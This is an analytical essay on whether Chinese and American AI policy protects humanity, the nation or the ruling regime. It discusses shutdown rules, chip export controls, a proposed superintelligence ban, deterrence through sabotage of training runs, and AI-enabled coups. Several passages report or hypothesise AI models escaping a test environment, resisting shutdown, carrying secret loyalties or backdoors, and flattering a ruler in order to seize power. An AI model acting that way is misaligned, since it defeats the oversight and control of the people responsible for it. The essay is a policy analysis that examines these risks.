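In September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. The CAC's standards committee and the Party's theory journal have both acknowledged threats to human survival in print, so Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, is too sweeping in writing that officials dismiss existential threats themselves as American fearmongering. It is safer to conclude that Beijing rejects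 the proposed slowdown.

The essay may not be only propaganda against the United States, however, because it doesn't demand that the leading AI companies stop. Those companies are American, so the demand would have embarrassed Washington and given Chinese companies time to catch up. Qing Yuan may have left this out because any pause that covered American companies would soon have covered Chinese ones too. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, which would also explain the omission.

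Chinese leaders could be sincerely alarmed and still refuse to slow down if they think the danger lies mostly in American laboratories. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies debate, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up. This was a weak excuse by August, when the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Qing Yuan later attributed the signs of escape to frontier models in general, without singling out American ones.

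The leadership may also be less sure than its journal suggests. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan says Americans fit every AI incident into a story that ends with machines matching or surpassing humans, whereas China's political leaders judge new evidence without that ending in mind. On his account, the incidents of 2026 could have changed minds in Beijing, but one essay doesn't show that they did.

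### Which humans are in control

Some doubts about these texts concern the phrase "human control". Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asks whose control Xi has in mind. She argues that Americans debate how to balance safety against speed, while the Chinese debate how to balance control against speed, and that the party-state worries most about losing command of information, data and social order. Worries about safety and control are hard to separate in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security.

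The phrase has a more ordinary meaning in China's rules for AI agents. Guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. They also require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. The passages on shutdown in Framework 3.0 are practical in the same way, since an AI that disables its own off switch would be outside everyone's control, including the Party's.

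"Human control" can mean different things even when an AI works properly. Suppose a chatbot helps its user write a petition for free elections. The user is fully in control of it, but from the Party's point of view, control has failed. A surveillance system that reliably obeys the secret police raises the opposite problem, because humans control it but the people it watches have no say. Neither case involves a risk of extinction, but a government could describe its rules for both as keeping AI under human control.

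Qing Yuan's essay can also be read politically. It defends the right of sovereign states to choose their own model of AI governance, and says that developing countries seek a balance between individual rights and the public interest, while Western countries start from the individual. These arguments would defend Chinese censorship against foreign criticism, whatever Qing Yuan thinks about the risk of extinction.

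The desire to keep political control can also be a reason to fear rogue AI. Thorbecke argues that Chinese officials prize control and are unlikely to tolerate autonomous machines that could weaken the Party's hold on power. She is right that this is a reason to take China's safety efforts seriously, because a model that resists shutdown endangers the Party as well as the public. But this motive gives officials reason to take only those precautions that leave the Party's power intact.

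### Evidence that would separate the readings

Legislation may provide the best test of what Chinese officials mean by human control of AI. Thorbecke reports that they recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If the law required developers to test whether a model resists correction, set a pass mark, and applied this even to models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, that would be strong evidence of concern about loss of control. Chinese companies would then bear costs and delays to address a danger that has little to do with political speech. If the law instead extended the existing checks on political content and called the result "controllable AI", that would support the view that human control means control by the Party.

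If the law also bound the state, that would be even stronger evidence that officials fear what a rogue system could do to everyone. Officials with that fear would have reason to apply the same shutdown tests to AI used by the army and the security ministry. An exemption for those agencies would be ambiguous evidence, because many governments exempt their armed forces from civilian rules, but it would mean the law did not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

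Chinese companies have recently done more than the law requires. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek has had an outside evaluator check whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot made a real sacrifice by weakening its newest model's hacking abilities, but this addresses misuse by people, not loss of control. These are decisions by companies, which may want to reassure foreign customers. They would be evidence about the government if regulators turned out to have requested them.

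On the diplomatic reading, warnings should cluster around summits, appear mostly where foreigners will notice them, and blame Americans. The record so far is mixed. On 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*'s website reprinted both the proposals and Qing Yuan's account of the risks, with the sentence on human survival unchanged. That counts slightly against the idea that the warning was only for the summit, though reprinting an article takes little effort. Framework 3.0 also concedes that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. This is an awkward admission for a document meant to make the United States look bad, because Chinese companies favour such models.

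Chinese officials could provide better evidence of their concern by discussing the failures of Chinese models as frankly as Zhong Yan discussed OpenAI's. A public investigation of how Kimi K3 got around its restrictions in the British test would embarrass a national champion, but it would also give foreign governments information they could use to prevent another escape. An official who cared only about China's image would have good reason to keep the findings secret.

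## The United States and the fear of falling behind a rival

American AI policy under President Trump has treated a Chinese lead as the main danger to avoid. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that competitors are racing to exploit AI and that American security therefore depends on "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025) observes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats American supremacy in AI as the foundation of national security.

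But a country can survive without dominance. Most countries are far behind the United States in AI and remain independent. According to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025), the White House compared the AI race to the space race and promised Americans "economic competitiveness" as well as security. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 but lasted another 22 years. The action plan shows that the administration wants to lead and believes security depends on it, but it does not explain how a Chinese lead would end American independence.

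### When a lead threatens survival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. It distinguishes two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state coerce others, for example with a cyberweapon that can wreck a country's infrastructure, but its victims could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability too. AI might locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, and the survival of other states would then depend on the monopolist's restraint.

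The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, so the clearest way a rival's AI could threaten its survival is by giving that rival a strategic monopoly. An official who argued that China might soon gain such a monopoly would be making a case about national survival. Trump's July 2026 remark about winning the AI race came close to that argument, but he did not say what was at stake for the losing country.

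Trump's conduct suggests that he was concerned about something less than national survival. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A president who thought Chinese AI might soon end American independence would probably not have let China buy the chips to develop it in return for a share of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it is also an argument about keeping an advantage rather than about survival.

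Trump has also refused to regulate American companies. By September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were calling for more government oversight, but Trump resisted, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. At his summits with Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump again argued against curbs, to keep what *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) calls his nation's edge.

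Some of the people who would bear the cost of regulation were asking for it, so wanting to spare the companies does not fully explain his refusal. He may have cared more about the American lead than about the risk to humanity, or he may have thought that risk was negligible. His public statements fit either explanation.

Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about the technology's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). American officials now use the phrase for ordinary chatbots and the chips that run them, so its use in a federal document does not mean that the government fears machines that surpass humans.

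### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Under a rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

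Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Leading companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips or more. The rule therefore also affects projects much smaller than those that might produce superintelligence.

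The stated purpose of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. According to the Bureau, those models could help a hostile military or intelligence service develop better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms, and spread "weaponized disinformation". The Bureau's examples do not include loss of control over AI.

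Weapons of mass destruction could threaten the nation's survival, while stolen algorithms mostly threaten its lead. The Bureau grouped all of these as possible threats to "national security or foreign policy interests", a category much wider than survival. Disinformation, the last item on the list, resembles the danger that China's security minister put first, but in the United States false stories can hurt an incumbent's opponents as easily as the incumbent.

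The rule restricts a rival's AI but not American AI, though American chip companies lose some sales. Someone who cared only about humanity might still support it, since a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. That argument works only if they use the time for safety, which the administration has declined to require. The Bureau can't be blamed for this, since it controls exports and has no general power over what companies train at home.

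Domestic politics may have influenced the timing of the remote access rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Before the rule was finished, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department push back on criticism. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation and suggests some friction inside the government. Officials who want to avoid a hostile congressional hearing are protecting their careers, which is different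 from protecting the nation or its system of government.

### A bill that names humanity

Six days before Trump's renaming order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Sanders told the Associated Press that he did not think people wanted to develop a system that "could act independently of human control".

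*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and might already include the best current models. The second covers any system capable of "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

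The second definition combines two objects of concern. An AI that took over the world would presumably overthrow the American government too. But insiders could also use an obedient AI to seize power in Washington, which would leave humans in charge. The two sponsors may have wanted to cover both possibilities, or may have thought voters would find the fall of their own government easier to imagine than the disempowerment of humanity.

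The bill would send violators to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It would also commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls. But their summary does not make the U.S. ban conditional on China adopting one. They therefore accept the risk that the Action Plan was meant to prevent, that the United States stops and its rival continues. This is the clearest American example of a proposal to give up a national advantage to protect humanity.

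Cappelletti writes that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, so its sponsors can support a ban without having to live with the consequences. Some AI company employees took a greater personal risk by endorsing it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe for humanity was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. His statement is good evidence of what he believes, but not of what the government believes.

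Much of the American public has some fear of AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which may have influenced its choice of questions. Polls like these also don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

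Elected leaders care about those votes, but electoral self-interest does not clearly favour either policy. A politician who only wanted to stay in office might support a ban because voters fear AI, or oppose one because voters fear China and like the economic growth. Every seat in the House was up for election six weeks after Casar introduced the bill. Sanders does not face voters until 2030, and Trump cannot run for president again, though each has a party to think about. Their interest in winning elections is a concern for their own careers rather than for regime survival.

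### Restraint through threatened sabotage

A government that wants an advantage and a legislator who fears for humanity disagree about whether the United States should stop. Hendrycks and colleagues offer states a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on caring about humanity. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument has five steps.

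1. A rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not it goes wrong. If the rival loses control of the system, it could kill everyone. If the rival keeps control, it could gain a strategic monopoly.
2. The threatened state would therefore rather wreck the project than wait for it to finish. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear weapons programme for a similar reason.
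3. It has the means. Its spies can find out what the rival is doing, and its hackers or recruited insiders can quietly corrupt the training of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is the precedent. If this fails, the state can attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten something else that the rival values.
4. The rival cannot protect itself well. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.
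5. The rival expects to lose the project before it is finished, so it does not start. The other side reasons in the same way.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could restrain a purely selfish government. Suppose the government values sole control of superintelligence at 100. It believes it has a 20% chance of losing control of the system, which it counts as a loss of 200 because its own country would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues think competition could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Without the threat of sabotage, the project's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the government goes ahead.

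Suppose that a rival will wreck the project with probability *s*, and that the government would then lose 30. The project is now worth (1 − *s*) × 40 − *s* × 30, or 40 − 70*s*. If *s* is greater than about 57%, this is negative and the government gives up the project, even though it places no value on anyone outside its borders. If it also cared about foreigners, and counted the loss of humanity as more than 400, it would give up the project even without the threat.

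A ruler who cared only about staying in power would also have reason to join this stand-off, because a foreign monopoly on superintelligence could end his rule as well as his country's independence. So if the United States and China both held back for fear of sabotage, observers could not tell from their restraint whether either government was protecting humanity, the nation or the regime.

Hendrycks and colleagues call extinction the worst foreseeable outcome of an AI race. They deny recommending attacks on other countries' data centres. They say they are describing a situation that already exists and suggesting how to keep it stable.

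### Where the threat fails to restrain

A leader might not believe the threat. In the example, a government that puts the chance of sabotage at 30% still values the project at 19 and proceeds. If it is wrong about its rival, the rival may attack its data centres, perhaps starting a war. Leaders who worry less about AI are harder to deter. If the same government thought it had only a 2% chance of losing control, it would proceed unless it put the chance of sabotage above 76%.

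If the United States and China built superintelligence together, neither would have a reason to sabotage the project, and other countries may not have the means. But the risk of extinction could be just as high as before. If each partner still valued success at 100 and the loss of its own country at 200, both would accept any risk of losing control up to one in three.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the stand-off will eventually end in a shared project. AI systems would slowly improve AI under joint supervision, and the partners would negotiate how to share the benefits and tolerate little risk. But if nobody wanted to sabotage the project, fear of sabotage could not keep the partners' tolerance for risk low. They would need another reason to be careful, such as concern for humanity or a much greater fear for their own countries than the one in the example.

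The threat also does little to prevent a gradual loss of control. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI because those that refused would fall behind, until people could no longer run them without it. A rival would have no single project to attack and would probably be handing over decisions too. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose other remedies, including AI forecasts to help the people in charge and legal duties of loyalty for AI systems.

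### Observability, escalation and red lines

Deterrence can't prevent a dangerous project that no rival notices. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its operators are using it to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. A better algorithm might also let a country build a dangerous system with less hardware than its rivals are looking for.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to fill much of the gap. They write that one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, so that no secrets leaked.

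They recommend that AI companies protect their models against well-funded terrorists, but not against the best efforts of the most capable states. This makes sense within their theory, because a rival that can't get in can't inspect or sabotage the project. Washington would be hard to persuade, however, since the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the theft of algorithms as one reason for restricting chips.

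*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but its main concern is escalation. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already proposed several safeguards against this. They wanted states to develop more ways to disable a project by cyberattack, build data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and agree not to fortify their data centres. The model for this agreement is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

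Covert sabotage carries the least risk of war, but it is also the least useful as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives an attacker cover. But a government that blames a bug will fix it and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge, and an attack that nobody recognises seems unlikely to contribute to that.

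It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In the nuclear stand-off, each side knew that launching missiles would bring retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state with a "destabilizing" AI project can expect sabotage if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, but they set no threshold in computing power or test scores. Their best candidate for a red line is fully autonomous AI research, which they name as one of three especially dangerous capabilities and the likely route to superintelligence. But companies automate research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when anyone crosses that line. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that defining thresholds for escalation is a "wicked problem" with no fixed solution.

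A vague red line can still deter a cautious government, which will stay well away from it. Official American policy is to move toward the line. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI at or beyond human level. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea because they think China would sabotage such a project rather than wait for it to succeed. By the same reasoning, a Chinese planner who took Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance literally would start preparing sabotage now. The chip rule strengthens the motive, because the further China falls behind, the less it has to lose if both countries' AI projects become targets.

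## AI that helps a ruler stay in power

AI that obeyed a ruler perfectly could guard him, spy for him and run his ministries. He would then have less need to keep anyone else content, so such AI might threaten everyone but him, whereas AI that escaped human control would threaten him too. Using AI this way sets regime survival directly against the interests of humanity.

### Supporters who can desert

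Even a dictator needs other people's support to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a general theory of government on this fact. In the theory, the "selectorate" is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of it or less. In a military dictatorship the coalition may be a few dozen generals and ministers. Leaders stay in office as long as they give their coalition more than a challenger can credibly offer.

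Selectorate theory explains why democracies tend to treat their people better without assuming that elected politicians are kinder. A leader who needs the support of a hundred people can buy it with money, jobs and monopolies. With ten million supporters to satisfy, a leader can't pay each of them much, and does better to spend on things that benefit everybody, such as roads, courts and peace.

It also explains why supporters stay loyal for less than a rival would offer them. Suppose a ruler has a revenue of 1,000 a year and needs 100 supporters, who can be drawn from a pool of 10,000 people. A challenger can promise the deserters all of the first year's revenue, or 10 each. But once in power, the challenger can pick new supporters from the 10,000, so each deserter has only a 1% chance of staying on the payroll. Suppose also that supporters value each year's pay at 80% of the previous year's,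 and that the challenger would eventually pay the same annual amount *x* as the ruler does now.

- Staying loyal is worth *x* + 0.8*x* + 0.64*x* and so on, which adds up to 5*x*.
- Deserting is worth 10 + 0.01 × 4*x*, or 10 + 0.04*x*.

The ruler needs to pay each supporter about 2.02, or 202 in total, which leaves 798 for himself. If only 200 people were eligible, a supporter who deserted would have a 50% chance of keeping the job, so the ruler would have to pay each supporter 3.33 and would keep 667.

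If machines do most of the work and the ruler needs only 10 supporters out of the 10,000, a challenger can offer each supporter 100, so the ruler has to pay them about 20 each. His total bill barely falls, from 202 to 200. If he needs nobody, it falls to zero. In this simple model, a dictator gains little by automating most of his army and a great deal by replacing the last few people who could turn it against him. Those people are the engineers who decide who controls the machines, and they are his new winning coalition until he replaces them.

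### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a ruler could eventually do without those people too. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They calculate that if such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand.

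The simplest danger is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. A general has to earn the loyalty of human troops and can lose it, but he could have loyalty built into machines.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. The executive could tell each generation of AI systems to build the loyalty into the next, until the army bought a compromised system. They acknowledge that in 2025 researchers could still train only basic, easily discovered deception into a model.

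A few people might get exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could design weapons without human staff who might alert the press, or hack into the army's existing robots. They would not need to control all of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a society loses a check on its government when machines replace its police and soldiers. A government that relies on human troops cannot do too much harm to the people they come from, because the troops may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army found other commanders who would. In August 1991, members of the KGB's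 Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal therefore protects people only when enough troops refuse, and a ruler with robot soldiers would not have to worry about refusal.

### Coups in democracies

Stable democracies have rarely had coups. Davidson and colleagues think AI could change this, and they describe how a coup might happen without anybody planning it at the start. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the president go ahead. In another, the armed forces hurry to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never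 settle which to obey if the two conflict.

A better instruction is hard to write because the authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. An AI system may also lack the facts about recent events needed to judge this, and its operators could give it false information.

Human officials face the same difficulty, but their refusals are public and damage a leader. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office ten months later. A justice department staffed by obedient AI would have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations.

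Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, have outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, and secure the models even against the company's own executives. They recommend that governments forbid partisan use of state AI, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

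Buying from several suppliers may be difficult. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. Davidson and colleagues want governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, because a sole project makes a coup much easier. This advice conflicts with some plans for preventing extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the United States and China will eventually build a single project under joint supervision to escape a dangerous race.

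A leader who means to seize power could remove many of the safeguards against it. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that one person cannot remove every safeguard, and that a leader may think of seizing power only when an easy opportunity appears. They add that leaders sometimes limit their own power, as George Washington did when he declined a third term. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, so their report is better evidence that AI could make a coup possible than that a coup is likely.

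Davidson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for democracies, but a dictator's own supporters have reason to want something similar. Davidson and colleagues warn that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI once he no longer needed them. Generals and party officials who understood this would want AI to answer to the party as an institution and not to its leader personally, which would protect the regime from its leader. Ordinary citizens would find it harder to press for such a rule, at least in China, where, according to Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026), the authorities suppress any form of independent organising.

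### Facial recognition and protest in China

Robot armies are still hypothetical, but Chinese police have bought facial recognition for years. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether local unrest leads police to buy more of it, and whether those purchases then reduce unrest.

The four economists collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from companies that make facial recognition. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next.

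Unrest did lead to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the economists also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to predict, since weather affects whether people turn out on a particular day but presumably not how many cameras the police want. They found a larger effect, between about 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

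Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The study instead tested whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology, and found that it did. An increase of one standard deviation in what the police owned cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by about half if they had also bought cameras to go with it. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no such effect, which suggests that policing made the difference, rather than good local government in general.

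There is strong evidence that the police bought AI in response to unrest, but weaker evidence that it reduced later unrest. In the simplest version of the test, the estimated reduction is only about twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data cover local protests, which are far less serious than a revolution, and end in 2020, before chatbots became widely available.

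A smaller finding in the same paper matters more for selectorate theory. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The police still needed people, but fewer of them were on the street, where they might have to decide whether to beat a crowd.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a security contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, so one regime's purchases can help other regimes obtain tools of control.

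More recent work finds the problem outside dictatorships as well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that the type of regime does not reliably predict which AI systems have features that enable authoritarian rule, and that these features need not involve advanced AI. Its sources cover cases ranging from a London police trial of live facial recognition to cameras in Russia's subways. A treaty that restricted only the most capable models would therefore leave much of this technology unrestricted.

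### Harari's warning to dictators

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators should be afraid of AI. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he calls them "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's *Nexus*). His reason is that an AI seeking power in a dictatorship would have to win over only one person.

Dictators already depend on subordinates for information about their own countries. Yuval Noah Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what reached him. An AI that sorted a ruler's intelligence reports, assessed his ministers' loyalty and drafted his orders would be in a similar position to Sejanus. In a passage reproduced by Newwz Space, Harari writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", not by escaping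 from a laboratory.

Harari thinks democracies are safer because power in them is dispersed. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning groups, and would have to deceive them all. In a speech transcribed in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he adds that the only thing missing for a takeover in an authoritarian regime is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

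Dictators also can't discipline a program through fear, as they do human subordinates, because they can't imprison or torture it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that autonomous AI agents could break the law and act seditiously, foreign ones could reach across borders, and workers who lost their jobs would become disaffected.

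If Harari is right, a ruler could become a figurehead for his own software long before AI was capable of killing everyone. Even a dictator who did not care about humanity or believe AI could cause extinction would then have a personal reason to take loss of control seriously.

The story of Sejanus supports Harari's argument mainly where a ruler has let one AI system replace all his informants. Tiberius did find out about Sejanus, reportedly after a warning from his sister-in-law, and had him executed in AD 31. A modern ruler might get no warning if all his information came through the same AI. The prediction about angry unemployed workers is less convincing, since AI that could do their jobs might also be able to police their protests.

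Harari's confidence in democracy also depends on human officials. A Supreme Court ruling against the president has force because officials carry it out, and Davidson and colleagues worry that AI loyal to the president could replace those officials. Democracies may be harder for an AI to take over by flattery, but their checks and balances would be much weaker if no human officials were left to refuse an order.

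### Limits on AI, or loyal AI

A frightened ruler could respond to Harari by using less AI or by demanding AI he could trust. His choice depends partly on how much he fears the people around him. The political scientist Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 were removed by insiders rather than by crowds or foreign armies.

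Suppose a dictator believes his generals have a 20% chance of overthrowing him in the next decade. AI soldiers would reduce this to 2%, but they would bring a 10% chance of a loss of control that destroys him and many other people. His total risk with the AI is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8%, so he deploys the soldiers, even though the population shares the 10% risk and gets nothing in return. A ruler whose generals posed only a 5% threat would refuse them. On these invented figures, Harari's warning would deter secure dictators but not insecure ones, who have the most to gain from replacing their generals.

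The insecure ruler would still want to reduce that 10%. He could pay for research into making AI obey, keep some human bodyguards, or set several AI systems to watch one another, as dictators have long done with human forces. Saddam Hussein had a Republican Guard to protect him from the regular army and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the Republican Guard. A ruler could take all of these precautions and still build AI as fast as possible.

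Government actions so far fit a demand for loyal AI better than a wish to limit AI. China makes companies test their chatbots' political answers before launch, but it has not limited how capable the models may become. When the security minister Chen Yixin described AI's threat to political security, he wrote about hostile forces turning the public against the Party, not about software misleading its leader. That omission is weak evidence, because few ministers would suggest in print that the leader might be fooled.

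Rulers who fund research into obedient AI may make everyone safer from extinction, but the same research makes robot police more dependable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* draws a related distinction between a government strengthening its control at the people's expense and the government and the people both losing control at once.

A ruler who relies on AI to take or keep power could lose that power to the AI itself or to a plotter. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about Davidson and colleagues' report, argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have humans keep it in check during the coup. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army could entrench a dictator but could also make coups more likely, because a plotter might capture it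 through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack. This may be a ruler's best selfish reason to keep some human soldiers. It gives him reason to be careful with his own AI, but little reason to sign an international limit unless he also fears what his rivals' AI might do.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Researchers who study threats to humanity's future usually include outcomes other than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) included anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and one of his scenarios was a repressive world government. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included a dystopia from which people could never recover, such as one that a small group imposes on everyone else.

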